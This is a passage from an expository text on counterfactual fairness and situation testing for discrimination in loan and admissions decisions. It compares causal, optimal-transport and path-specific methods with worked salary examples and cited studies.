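The results for individual women use k = 15, and each group has 16 members because it also includes the complainant or her counterfactual. In one woman's case, the bank refused 9 of the 16 women and none of the men. The difference is 0.56 and the lower limit is 0.36, so her case is significant. In another's, the bank refused all 16 women and 15 of the 16 men, approving only her own counterfactual. The difference is 0.06 and the lower limit is −0.04, so her case is not significant. Under counterfactual fairness, her case is a clear violation because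 the test compares her only with her counterfactual, even though the bank also refused the men most similar to him.

The interval can understate uncertainty when the groups are small. For a third woman, the bank refused everyone in the control group and nobody in the test group. The formula then gives a lower limit of exactly 1, which implies no uncertainty even though the comparison includes only 32 people. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention that exact methods exist for small samples. The interval also does not account for the possibility that the causal model, and therefore the counterfactual, is wrong.

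### The simulated loans

Alvarez and Ruggieri first tried the method on 5,000 loan applicants simulated from equations they wrote. Being a woman lowers salary by 15,000 on average. It also lowers the account balance by about 5,700, partly because people with lower salaries save less. The bank ignores sex and approves an applicant if salary plus five times the balance exceeds 225,000. It approves about 39% of the women and 61% of the men.

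The woman from the example is not a victim under this rule. Her score is 70,240 and her counterfactual's is 120,056, so the bank would refuse both. The pair shows how the method chooses its test group, but an example of discrimination would need a woman closer to the threshold.

The table gives the number of cases for these loans and for a law school experiment, both at k = 15, with the number of statistically significant cases in brackets. For the two kinds of situation testing, the counts come from comparing the groups without the complainants and their counterfactuals.

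| Data and protected attribute | Counterfactual situation testing | Ordinary situation testing | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated loans, sex | 288 (272) | 55 (44) | 376 (241) |
| Law school, race | 256 (244) | 33 (28) | 231 (190) |
| Law school, sex | 78 (43) | 77 (57) | 56 (20) |

The 288 women include all 55 found by ordinary situation testing. For the other 233, the bank refused 92% of the women in the control groups and 99% of the men with similar finances, so an all-else-equal comparison showed no disadvantage. The bank refused 5% of the men in the adjusted test groups, who earned about 11,000 more.

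The bank's rule ignores sex, so the 55 cases reflect imperfect matching. If the men in the test groups had had exactly the same finances as the women, the bank would have refused both at the same rate. But the men earned 96,182 on average and the women 94,372. Near the threshold, a gap this small was enough for the bank to refuse 59% of the women and 15% of the men.

When Alvarez and Ruggieri included the complainants and their counterfactuals in the groups, the number of cases rose from 288 to 420, made up of all 376 violations of counterfactual fairness and 44 women for whom the bank's decision was counterfactually fair. They see the 44 as evidence that a counterfactually fair model can still discriminate in borderline cases. But in the examples they list, the bank had approved both the woman and her counterfactual. The method flagged her because the bank had refused some of the women grouped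 with her. This may reveal a pattern, but it would be odd to call a woman who received her loan a victim of individual discrimination.

### The law school experiment

The second experiment uses the survey of 21,790 law students that Kusner and colleagues had analysed, and treats the students as applicants to a highly selective school. Women make up 43.8% of them and non-white students 16.1%. Alvarez and Ruggieri invented the admission rule, so no real school made these decisions. It admits a student if

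0.6 × undergraduate grade average + 0.4 × admission test score > 20.8

The threshold comes from the median grades and test scores at Yale. Only 505 students (2.3%) pass. The pass rate is roughly 1% for non-white students and 2.6% for white students, and 1.8% for women and 2.7% for men.

Despite the weights, the rule depends almost entirely on the test, because grades go up to 4 and test scores go up to 48. One grade point counts the same as 1.5 test points, and even a student with perfect grades needs a test score of about 46.

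Adjusting the comparison for the effects of race makes a large difference. Counterfactual situation testing flags 256 non-white students, nearly eight times the 33 that ordinary situation testing flags. Counterfactual fairness flags 231.

For sex, the two kinds of situation testing flag 78 and 77 women, so the choice of comparator hardly affects the total. Ordinary situation testing finds more statistically significant cases, 57 compared with 43. Which method flags more people also depends on the size of the groups. Alvarez and Ruggieri report 117 cases for ordinary situation testing and 106 for the counterfactual version with k = 25, but 492 and 605 with k = 500. The results for sex probably differ from those for race because sex changes grades and test scores much less than race does in the fitted model. A woman's counterfactual therefore has nearly the same scores as she does, and both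 methods compare her with nearly the same men.

Results for non-white women support the same conclusion. Alvarez and Ruggieri tested these women separately for race and for sex, and both tests flagged eight of them. A single test that treated being a non-white woman as one attribute flagged 130. Among the women whom only the combined test flagged, the separate test for race showed average refusal rates of 93% in the control groups and 23% in the test groups. For sex, the rates were 96% and 94%. Most of these women would therefore fail to prove discrimination on both grounds. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that EU law recognises claims based on several separate grounds but not on their intersection, and they regard the gap between 8 and 130 as support for legal scholars who want this to change. Part of the gap arises because a woman had to be flagged by two tests to count among the 8, but by only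 one to count among the 130.

These counts don't show which method is more accurate, because the true number of discrimination cases is unknown. A method that flagged everybody would have the highest count. The counts also grow with k, even though the decisions stay the same. For race, counterfactual situation testing finds 503 cases at k = 250, about twice as many as at k = 15. If k grew until the groups included all women and all men, every woman would have the same Δp, equal to the overall gap in refusal rates. In the loan data, this gap is about 21 percentage points, and the method would flag all 1,712 women, rich or poor. It would then be testing demographic parity instead of individual treatment.

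The simulation's equations are correct by construction, but they don't determine how many women the bank discriminated against. Someone who holds the bank responsible for the effects of the pay gap will count the women whose counterfactuals would have received a loan, while someone who holds it responsible only for its own use of sex will count none. For the law students, the causal model is itself an assumption, and researchers also disagree about whether a counterfactual person has to resemble people in the observed world.

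Alvarez and Ruggieri admit that their method can sound like a "self-fulfilling prophecy". If group membership lowers people's scores and a decision depends heavily on those scores, an adjusted comparison will tend to show a disadvantage. They reply that the method provides only initial evidence, after which the decision-maker can try to justify its criteria. In their example, even if the comparison showed a disadvantage for hundreds of women, the bank could still persuade a court that it needs to consider income and savings.

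## What the counterfactual world takes over from the observed one

A counterfactual person comes out of a model of society as it is. This leads to an objection to counterfactual fairness that does not depend on any mistake in the model:

1. The structural causal model describes the observed world. In the salary example, employers really do pay people according to X = 50 − 12A + U.
2. The intervention changes A for one person and leaves every other equation in place.
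3. Some of those equations embody injustice. The term −12A does, if women earn 12,000 less for no good reason.
4. The counterfactual world therefore contains the same injustice, with one person moved within it.

Steps 1 and 2 describe how the method works, so a critic would have to dispute step 3. Someone who thinks the pay gap results from free choices, for example, can agree that the counterfactual world keeps the gap and see nothing wrong with that.

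The conclusion is about the equations, which can contain a penalty even if nobody in the counterfactual world is subject to it. Alvarez and Ruggieri compute a counterfactual for every woman in their simulated loan data, which shows what would have happened if all the applicants had been men. Nobody in that world earns less for being a woman, but the penalty is still in the equation, so any woman added to that world would earn less.

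The philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals explains why the penalty stays. On his view, "if she had been a man, she would have got the loan" is true if she gets the loan in the worlds most similar to ours in which she is a man. Making one applicant a man changes only that applicant's sex and its effects, whereas removing the pay gap too would change the salaries of millions of people. Alvarez and Ruggieri similarly describe the counterfactual distribution as the closest possible parallel world to the factual one. If the counterfactual world is meant to be as close as possible to ours, it should keep the pay gap.

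However, closeness does not determine the counterfactual by itself. A man could resemble the woman in salary or in background factors, with the same pay equation in either case, and somebody has to decide which similarity matters more.

### Women as men have the men's salaries

If nothing in the model causes A and the background factors U are independent of A, as is commonly assumed, the counterfactual world reproduces an entire distribution from the observed one. Independence means that U has the same distribution among women and men. Salary is X = f(A, U), which here is 50 − 12A + U.

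- As men, the women would earn f(0, U), with the values of U that women have.
- U has the same distribution in both groups, so f(0, U) does too.
- For men, A is already 0, so f(0, U) is the salary they actually earn.

In symbols, for any salary x:

P(f(0, U) ≤ x | A = 1) = P(f(0, U) ≤ x | A = 0) = P(X ≤ x | A = 0)

The women's counterfactual salaries therefore have exactly the men's observed distribution. In the lender's records, U is spread evenly from −20 to 20, so women earn 18,000 to 58,000 and men earn 30,000 to 70,000. If they were men, the women would also earn 30,000 to 70,000. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) proves the same result for any number of features. It notes that the assumptions are common in fairness research because sex, race and age have no observable causes.

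They also prove that a counterfactually fair rule then satisfies demographic parity. Each woman gets the same decision as her counterfactual, and the counterfactuals have the same distribution of characteristics as the men, so women and men have the same approval rate.

The result can fail if the people in the records are a selected group. Suppose women apply for loans only if their U is above 0, while men apply whatever their U is. The women who apply have an average U of 10. If they were men, they would earn 60,000 on average, 10,000 more than the men who apply.

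Where the assumptions hold, the counterfactual men are no better or worse off than real men. If real men owe part of their pay to an unfair advantage, the counterfactual men have that advantage too.

### Matching without a causal model

Since the women's counterfactuals will have the men's distribution anyway, a tester could match the two groups directly and skip the equations. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) does this with optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total change, measured here as the squared distance between each woman's features and those of the man she is paired with. The pairs must cover the whole distribution of men, so a woman is not always paired with the man most like her.

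With salary as the only feature, the optimal solution keeps everyone's rank among their own sex. The woman who earns 40,000 earns more than 55% of women, so her match is the man who earns more than 55% of men. His salary is 52,000, the same as in the causal model.

The tester then runs the classifier on both members of each pair and collects the people who receive a different decision from their match. Black and colleagues call this group the flipset. They tried the method on a Chicago dataset used to identify people at risk of involvement in violent crime, with a classifier they had deliberately biased to rely on drug arrests. The classifier marked 3,683 Black people as high risk, and 1,290 of them had white matches whom it marked as low risk. Only 4 of the 37,877 Black people it marked as low risk had a high-risk match.

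On the law school data, Black and colleagues compared their transport matches with counterfactuals from the causal model of Kusner and colleagues. They used a classifier that predicted whether a student would finish in the top half of the class. The classifier treated 811 students worse than their causal counterfactuals and 835 worse than their transport matches, and it treated nobody better in either comparison. The two groups differed slightly, since the transport method tended to flag Black applicants with higher grades and test scores.

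This agreement is weaker support for the causal model than it may seem, because two methods that share an assumption can agree even if that assumption is false. De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport and the causal model give the same counterfactuals if the causal equations are linear with additive background factors, the features are continuous and the assumptions of the previous proof hold. The methods can also disagree. For example, no optimal transport map gives the causal counterfactuals if the attribute's effect on one feature grows with the square of another feature.

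### Where the observed world enters the comparison

The pay equation is the most obvious way for existing inequality to reach the counterfactual world, but an equation can carry over injustice even if A is not one of its inputs. Suppose employers pay part-time workers unfairly little per hour. A woman who works part-time might work full-time as a man, in which case her counterfactual would avoid the low rate. But the pay rule is unchanged, so a counterfactual man who still works part-time gets the same low rate.

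A model can wrongly attribute part of the penalty to background factors, U. Suppose that being a woman lowers salary by 12,000 on average but lowers one particular woman's salary by 20,000, from 60,000 to 40,000. A model with a single penalty of 12,000 gives her a U of 2 and a counterfactual salary of 52,000, so it treats the other 8,000 of her loss as part of her background. This is a modelling error, but U also includes disadvantages that the method leaves alone by design. For example, if she went to a bad school and would have gone to the same one as a boy, the method keeps that school in her counterfactual.

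The causal graph determines which features can change. If the modeller leaves out the arrow from sex to salary, the woman's counterfactual also earns 40,000, and the decision to refuse her looks fair.

The choice of a standard matters as well. The equation X = 50 − 12A + U describes a penalty of 12,000 for women, but it gives exactly the same salaries as

X = 44 + 6(1 − A) − 6A + U

which describes a bonus of 6,000 for men and a penalty of 6,000 for women. Without either, the woman with a U of 2 would earn 46,000. No salary record can show which description is right. Counterfactual fairness itself requires only the same decision in both worlds, so refusing the woman and her counterfactual would satisfy it. The men's position becomes the standard when a court or tester treats the man's outcome as the one she should have had.

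Black and colleagues give an example where the standard is harder to choose. People in one simulated group have three prior arrests on average, and people in the other have one. Their method pairs people who have two to four arrests with people who have one, and it flags 2,572 of the 10,000 people in the more often arrested group. This pairing is reasonable if the police arrest that group too readily. If the number of arrests is a strong indicator of reoffending, Black and colleagues think it makes more sense to compare people with similar numbers of arrests.

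Finally, a classifier learns from recorded outcomes, and these can be biased even if its inputs are not. Suppose the lender trains a classifier on its 200 past decisions, with U as its only input. Among people with U between −4 and 8, the lender had approved all 30 men and refused all 30 women, so the classifier gives anyone in that range a 50% chance of approval. This score is counterfactually fair because it depends only on U. But it would have been 100% if the lender had treated the women like the men, so the old penalty on women now lowers the scores of both sexes.

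Recorded outcomes can also distort a match. In one test on the Chicago data, Black and colleagues compared only people whom the records classed as high risk. This group included 5,335 Black people with a wide range of ages and 629 white people, all quite young, so the method paired some older Black people with younger white people. Because the classifier treats youth as a sign of risk, it rated those older people as safer than their matches, which made it appear to favour them.

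### A penalty set too low

Suppose the modeller thinks the penalty is 5,000 when it is really 12,000. For the woman who earns 40,000, the first step of the computation now gives 40 = 50 − 5 + U, so U = −5. As a man, she would earn 50 − 5 = 45, which is below the lender's threshold of 46. According to the audit, the lender would have refused her anyway.

With the correct penalty, the audit finds all 30 women earning from 34,000 up to 46,000 who would have got a loan as men. With the lower penalty, it finds only the 12 or so who earn at least 41,000. If a lender tries to be fair by using the model with the lower penalty and approving anyone whose estimated U is at least −4, it accepts men who earn at least 46,000 and women who earn at least 41,000. Women who earn between 34,000 and 41,000 are still refused loans because of the pay gap, but the rule passes an audit that uses the same model.

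The modeller could notice a gap in the average salaries. The average woman earns 38,000, so a penalty of 5,000 implies that background factors (U) average −7 for women and 0 for men. As men, the women would earn 43,000 on average, which is 7,000 less than real men earn. This gap is an error only if U has the same distribution in both groups. Someone who believes that women on average choose less well-paid work, and that sex does not cause the choice, can keep the penalty at 5,000 and attribute the remaining 7,000 to background factors, and the salary records are consistent with either view.

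### Different models for the same records

Even with the same penalty, two models can give different counterfactuals. Suppose men's salaries are 50 + U and women's are 38 − U, so that whatever helps a man's career hurts a woman's. U runs evenly from −20 to 20, so women still earn from 18,000 to 58,000 and men from 30,000 to 70,000. Making everybody a man would still raise women's average salary by 12,000, but the results for individual women would be very different. The table also includes a model in which a woman's salary gives no information about what she would earn as a man.

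| Woman's salary | As a man, if U has the same effect on both sexes | As a man, if U has opposite effects | As a man, if the two salaries are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42, refused | 58, approved | 30 to 70, with a 60% chance of approval |
| 40 | 52, approved | 48, approved | 30 to 70, with a 60% chance of approval |
| 50 | 62, approved | 38, refused | 30 to 70, with a 60% chance of approval |

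If U has the same effect on both sexes, 30 women lose a loan because of their sex and none gain one. If it has opposite effects, 60 lose one and 30 gain one. The net loss is 30 either way, which is the difference between the groups' approval rates. The records therefore determine the net effect on women but not which women are affected.

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) discusses the same freedom for a medical treatment, where an analyst may want to change what would have happened to each patient without changing the model's results for groups. De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, point out that there are infinitely many ways to match two continuous distributions. A trial can show that a treatment works in general, but not whether one particular patient would have recovered with the other treatment.

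Some matches are easier to defend than others. De Lara and Ganassali describe a PhD programme that compares applicants from two institutions with different grade distributions. If the difference comes from the institutions and not the students, it makes sense to treat someone in the top 5% at one like someone in the top 5% at the other. Matching women and men by salary rank needs a similar assumption. Matching by rank also becomes ambiguous when there are several features. De Lara and Ganassali compare three standard methods that all preserve rank for a single feature but can produce different matches for two or more.

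The choice of causal graph adds further uncertainty. Valério and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with a protected attribute and two features, had a program search for graphs that fit 100 random resamples of the data, and audited classifiers under each graph. They measured the share of negative decisions that would have been positive if the person had belonged to the other group. Using the same data and classifier each time, they found an average of 20.5% (95% interval 0% to 60%) when they allowed any graph. The average was 57.9% (50% to 66.7%) when they specified that neither feature could cause the attribute, and 0.4% (0% to 6.7%) when they instead ruled out only an arrow from the attribute to the first feature.

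A narrow interval therefore shows that the permitted graphs agree, but they may agree because a restriction is wrong. In a test with Florida court records, Valério and colleagues specified that race, age and sex have no causes. With this restriction, one classifier would have reversed 28.2% of its predictions of reoffending for Black defendants if they had been white, and both ends of the interval were also 28.2%. The method still assumes no hidden variables, and this test used linear equations.

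Such restrictions can also be reasonable. Few people would object to assuming, for example, that a person's occupation does not determine their sex. Without restrictions, an audit of classifiers trained on US census data found no discrimination by sex, but with high uncertainty. After Valério and colleagues specified that sex, race, age and native country have no causes, the audit found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women.

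*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) studies how to advise rejected applicants when the causal graph is uncertain. In its mortgage example, the data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The least demanding advice under either graph leads to another refusal if the other graph is correct. Advice to change both savings and debt works under both graphs but is slightly more demanding for the applicant.

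In a simulation with 20 variables, Li and colleagues found advice that worked under every candidate graph for only 341 of 1,000 people. When they relaxed this requirement, 436 people received advice, but the number it actually worked for fell from 251 to 184. A fairness audit would face a similar choice. If it reported discrimination only when every plausible graph showed it, it would leave many complaints undecided. Requiring only a majority of graphs to show it would lead to more errors.

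### Whether counterfactual people must resemble real ones

One way to limit this freedom is to require counterfactual people to look like real members of the other group. Alvarez and Ruggieri question this requirement. They accept that biased causal knowledge produces a biased counterfactual distribution, but argue that even with an unbiased model, it may be "counterintuitive and even counterproductive" to judge the counterfactual world by the factual one. Indirect discrimination law is meant to correct a status quo that is not neutral, and that purpose may require a counterfactual that does not fit the status quo.

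Alvarez and Ruggieri's doubts arose from their loan simulation. Some women's counterfactuals got loans while most men with similar finances did not, so these cases were not statistically significant. Although one could call such counterfactuals unreliable, Alvarez and Ruggieri argue that they represent what should have happened to the women according to the causal model. They still expect most testers to keep using all-else-equal comparisons, which are easier to justify.

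Requiring counterfactual people to resemble real ones helps avoid implausible cases. When De Lara and colleagues applied a linear causal model to the law school data, some counterfactual students had grade averages above 4.0, the highest possible. Changing only a person's sex can also produce an unusual person, such as a woman who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg. Optimal transport turns a man of 190 cm and 80 kg into a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg. Black and colleagues add that a classifier may respond unreliably to people unlike those in its training data.

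Without the requirement, a modeller would also lose one of the few available checks. If the modeller put the penalty at 20,000, the best-paid woman would earn 78,000 as a man, although no man in the records earns more than 70,000. This is a clear warning about the 20,000 figure, but a modeller who drops the requirement could dismiss it by replying that the observed world is no guide.

But likeness is a weak check because it applies only to groups. The model in which U has opposite effects on women and men passes it perfectly. De Lara and colleagues prove that for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity, some way of matching the groups makes it counterfactually fair. For example, a lender could approve the 60 best-paid men and the 60 worst-paid women. If it matches the worst-paid women with the best-paid men, everybody gets the same decision as their match. De Lara and colleagues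 warn that companies could use this freedom to make a discriminatory system look fair, and they want anyone who chooses a matching to justify it.

The loan simulation also supports Alvarez and Ruggieri's doubts less than they suggest. In their equations, nothing causes sex and the background factors do not depend on it, so by the proof above, the women's counterfactual finances should have the same distribution as the simulated men's, apart from errors in estimating the penalty. They are unrepresentative only in comparison with the women. A world that really differs from the status quo would require different equations, and observed data could not show whether those equations were right. Alvarez and Ruggieri leave the use of counterfactuals to test for a "desired status quo" to future work.

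### Measuring a disadvantage

The objection at the start of this section is that injustice in the counterfactual world is a defect. Defenders of the method can reply that the counterfactual world has to keep the unjust structure in order to measure the disadvantage it causes. If the modeller deleted the term −12A, the applicant with a U of 2 would earn 52,000 both as a woman and as a man. The comparison would show no disadvantage, although she actually loses 12,000 a year.

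Alvarez and Ruggieri measure the effect of sex by comparing the women's observed finances with their counterfactual ones. They think this comparison is useful evidence even if a court accepts the bank's reasons for considering income, because it shows that the bank relies on information that is not neutral.

This is a good answer to the objection that keeping the pay gap is a mistake, but it does not show that the counterfactual world is fair or that decisions should be based on it. A gap of 12,000 between a woman's actual and counterfactual salaries is the same whether women earn too little, men earn too much or both. Even if 52,000 is the right salary for her, that does not settle whether a lender should act as if she earned it.

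The measurement also gives only a total. Suppose 8,000 of the gap comes from employers who pay women less for the same work and 4,000 from women's choice of occupation. The woman's counterfactual earns 52,000 however the 12,000 is divided. A lender that considers the 4,000 acceptable would compare her with a man who earns 48,000, but it would first have to decide which effects of sex to keep.

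## Choosing which group differences to keep

Path-specific counterfactual fairness lets a decision-maker remove some effects of a protected attribute and keep others. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same if the attribute had been different along the unfair paths only. A path is a chain of arrows in the causal graph from the attribute to the decision. Ordinary counterfactual fairness is the special case in which every path counts as unfair.

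The usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley. In a dataset of 4,526 applicants, the university admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. The women had applied more often to departments with low admission rates. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, note that women had a slightly higher acceptance rate than men after adjustment for department. Chiappa and Gillam regard the effect of sex through department choice as not unfair, so they would leave it in place.

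### Dividing the salary penalty

Suppose that the 12,000 penalty in the salary example has two parts. Women tend to work in lower-paid occupations, which costs them 7,000 on average, and they earn 5,000 less than men in the same occupation. Let M be the salary that men usually earn in a person's occupation, in thousands:

M = 50 − 7A + U₁

X = M − 5A + U₂

U₁ stands for the other influences on occupation and U₂ for the other influences on pay within an occupation. Substituting the equation for M into the equation for X gives X = 50 − 12A + U₁ + U₂, which is the original salary equation with U split into U₁ and U₂.

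The applicant earns 40,000, while men in her occupation usually earn 45,000. If the lender accepts the effect of sex on occupation but not women's lower pay within her occupation, it can compute her comparison salary with a method from *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), which goes through the model twice.

1. Infer the background factors. Her occupation gives 45 = 50 − 7 + U₁, so U₁ = 2. Her salary gives 40 = 45 − 5 + U₂, so U₂ = 0.
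2. Run the model with A = 1. This reproduces the observed world, where M is 45 and X is 40.
3. Run it again with A = 0, but change A only along the unfair path. The pay equation now uses A = 0, while M keeps its value of 45 from the previous run. Her salary becomes 45 − 0 + 0 = 45.

Researchers write this result as X(0, M(1)), the salary she would have if employers paid her as a man but she still had the occupation she has as a woman. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, use such mixed counterfactuals to define the two parts of an effect. They average over a population, but in this example the amounts are the same for everyone:

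Direct effect = X(0, M(1)) − X(1, M(1)) = 45 − 40 = 5

Indirect effect = X(0, M(0)) − X(0, M(1)) = 52 − 45 = 7

A path-specific effect extends the idea to any set of paths. The attribute changes along the chosen paths and keeps its old value along all the others. If the model also included working hours, the lender could separate the effect through occupation from the effect through hours. *Privilege Scores* likewise divides a person's total advantage into a direct effect and contributions from other variables.

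| Effects of sex that the lender keeps | Her comparison salary | Decision at a threshold of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | Approve |
| The effect on occupation | 45 | Refuse |
| The effects on occupation and on pay within it | 40 | Refuse |

A fair lender that accepts the effect of sex on occupation would add 5,000 to every woman's salary and so approve women who earn at least 41,000. About 42 of the 100 women in its records would get loans, up from 30 under the old rule. That is still fewer than the 60 of 100 men who would get them, but the lender leaves this gap deliberately because it has accepted the effect on occupation.

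### The same figure from a modelling error

The model that mistakenly sets the whole penalty at 5,000 also gives a comparison salary of 45,000 and a threshold of 41,000 for women, so an auditor who saw only the results could not tell whether they came from that mistake or from a deliberate choice about which differences to keep.

The path-specific model has an arrow from sex to occupation that accounts for 7,000 and that someone has labelled acceptable. A complainant can dispute that label, for example by showing that employers in better-paid occupations turn women away. In the mistaken model, the 7,000 is hidden in women's background factors, and nobody has labelled it acceptable.

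Missing arrows are a practical problem when a program infers the graph from data. In *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025), researchers built an artificial dataset in which sex and race directly affect income. A standard discovery method called PC missed both arrows, so it gave a low bias score.

In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three methods, PC, GES and FCI, on the same US census data. PC found a direct arrow from sex to salary and further paths through marital status, working hours and other variables. GES found no path from race to salary. FCI left most of the relationships unresolved, and marital status was the only one of the four personal characteristics with a fully directed path to salary. Zanna and colleagues warn against reading a missing path as evidence that race has no effect on pay.

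Even with the right arrows, the split into 5,000 and 7,000 can be wrong. Suppose confidence helps people enter well-paid occupations and negotiate higher pay once there. If the records do not include confidence, comparing women and men in the same occupation can give the wrong direct effect. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) criticizes the usual Berkeley analysis for assuming that no hidden factor affects both department choice and admission.

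When the data do not determine an effect, Nabi and Shpitser suggest trying to measure the hidden factor, calculating upper and lower limits for the effect, or removing a larger set of paths whose combined effect can be computed. The larger set is a safe substitute only if its effect is at least as big as the unfair one. Nabi and Shpitser reject deleting arrows until the calculation works, which they call "redefining success".

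### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues attach the labels to variables instead of whole paths. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, such as department choice at Berkeley. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if some path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. A proxy is a variable that the attribute influences and that should not affect the prediction, such as a person's name or the language spoken at home. A prediction is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to a different value would leave the distribution of predictions unchanged:

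P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′))

Here P inside the brackets is the proxy, and "do" marks an intervention.

The two labels rest on opposite presumptions. On what Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic viewpoint, every path is a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it. On the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy. The presumption therefore determines whether someone has to give reasons for keeping a group difference or for removing it. With no labels in the salary example, the skeptic compares the applicant with a man who earns 52,000, and the benevolent observer compares her with a man who earns 40,000.

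If occupation is a resolving variable, the procedure of Kilbertus and colleagues cancels the direct effect of sex on salary by adding 5A to salary, which gives the threshold of 41,000 for women. The lender has to know the applicant's sex to do this. Otherwise, it would have to ignore salary and judge people by occupation alone.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that recorded data cannot in general show whether a prediction involves unresolved discrimination, even after someone has chosen the resolving variables. They construct two causal models that produce the same records and the same best prediction, but the prediction involves unresolved discrimination in only one of them.

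*Simulating counterfactuals* (Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola, 2023) uses a fixed rule instead of separate labels. Its fairness test holds constant every variable that directly affects the outcome, apart from the protected attributes. In recruitment, changing an applicant's gender may change her given name, but her education stays the same because it affects job performance.

They tried the test on three simulated credit-scoring models with 1,000 simulated applicants. One model could use every variable, including gender and ethnicity. For at least one applicant, changing these attributes moved the predicted risk of default by 57 percentage points. Another model left out gender and ethnicity but could use possible proxies such as address, and its largest change was 25 points. The third used only permitted variables that directly affect default, including income, savings, education and type of job,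 and its predictions never changed.

The test is useful for finding proxies, but the third model was bound to pass because the test holds all of that model's inputs constant. The lender in the salary example would also pass, as it does in an all-else-equal comparison, because salary affects repayment, so the test would hold it at 40,000.

### Removing unfair effects from a prediction

Nabi and Shpitser build the choice of paths into model training by looking for the model that best fits the records while keeping the unfair effect within set limits. They describe the result as a hypothetical "fair world" that is as close as possible to the observed one.

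In their main example, Nabi and Shpitser predict whether people in the US census data earn more than $50,000. They treat the direct effect of sex and its effects through marital status as unfair, but accept its other effects through education, occupation, working hours and type of employer. In an unconstrained model, a woman's odds of a high income would be 3.16 times as high if she were treated as a man along the unfair paths. When they required this ratio to stay between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 82% to 72%.

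Much of the loss comes from how the method treats new people. A woman's recorded marital status, education and job all carry some of the unfair effect, so Nabi and Shpitser average over the values these variables might have had. The prediction then uses only her sex, age and nationality. A surgeon and a cleaner get the same prediction if they are women of the same age and nationality, even though the method accepts an effect of sex through occupation.

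Chiappa and Gillam avoid this by correcting a person's variables instead of discarding them. They compute a counterfactual in the usual three steps, but set the attribute to a baseline value only along the unfair arrows. For a linear model, *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the correction as a formula. If a is the actual attribute, ā the baseline and θ the combined strength of the unfair paths, then

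corrected value = observed value + θ(ā − a)

For the applicant, a is 1, ā is 0 and θ is −5, so the corrected salary is 40 + 5 = 45. If the path through occupation is unfair too, θ is −12 and the corrected salary is 52.

Correcting one variable also changes the variables that depend on it. Suppose the lender also considers savings, which rise by 200 for every 1,000 of salary, and the applicant has saved 10,000. Raising her salary by 5,000 raises her savings to 11,000. The new figure still reflects her own thrift and any effect of sex on saving that the lender has accepted.

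If the model misses part of the unfair effect, that part stays in the background factors, as happens when a penalty is set too low. To reduce this risk, Chiappa and Gillam add hidden variables and penalise the model when these differ between women and men. This assumes that women and men have similar background factors.

On the census data, with the same paths labelled unfair, Chiappa and Gillam's uncorrected predictions were about 83% accurate. After 5,000 training steps, the corrected predictions were 81.7% accurate, but the hidden variable for marital status still differed greatly between the sexes. By 8,000 steps, most of that difference had gone and accuracy was 80.2%. After 20,000 steps, accuracy was 74.0%, which Chiappa and Gillam say is no better than a dummy classifier. By that standard, Nabi and Shpitser's constrained model, at 72%, is very poor. But accuracy here means agreement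 with recorded incomes, which contain the effects that both methods try to remove, so a fair prediction should be somewhat less accurate.

### Reasons to keep the occupational difference

One reason to keep a difference is that it matters for the decision. Nabi and Shpitser imagine a construction firm that gives applicants a strength test. Women may do worse on average, but the work requires strength, so the path from sex through the test to the hiring decision can be fair. The same test would be unfair for accountants. They also think the firm should not count an applicant's number of children against her, even if it is related to sex.

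US employment law contains a similar idea. As *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains, an employer may defend a practice that disadvantages a protected group by showing that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a long dispute over how broadly this defence applies, since anything that raises profits could in some sense be necessary. An employee can still win by proposing an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less disparity.

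*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) turns business necessity into a test for each effect. The prediction must exclude any effect that is not necessary, and each necessary effect must be as large in the prediction as in the real outcome. A lender that accepted the occupational difference could therefore count it only as much as it affects repayment.

Another reason to keep a group difference is respect for people's choices. A woman may have knowingly picked a lower-paid occupation because she likes the work. Comparing her with a man in a different occupation treats her preference as a harm. It also means the lender would rely on income from a job she didn't want and does not have.

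### Reasons to remove it

A choice may look different once we know what led people to make it. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, return to college admissions and are more cautious than Chiappa and Gillam had been a year earlier. They say that rejecting more women because of department choice could be fair in terms of the college's responsibility but unfair in terms of society's, if women avoid some departments because other people discourage them. If the college lowered admission rates in the departments that women prefer, the college itself would be acting unfairly.

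Zanna and colleagues raise the same problem for education and employment history. A dataset may record people's qualifications but not their unequal access to good schools, which makes education look like a purely individual characteristic. It may also record their past jobs but not the employers who rejected them or the relatives they had to care for.

Nabi and Shpitser studied Florida data on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. For illustration, they assumed that any effect of race through prior convictions was fair, and removed only the direct effect. Chiappa and Isaac, however, argue that police concentrate on a small number of neighbourhoods, often with many non-white residents, so race can also affect a person's number of prior arrests unfairly. Someone who accepts their argument would also have to correct for race's unfair effect on the criminal record.

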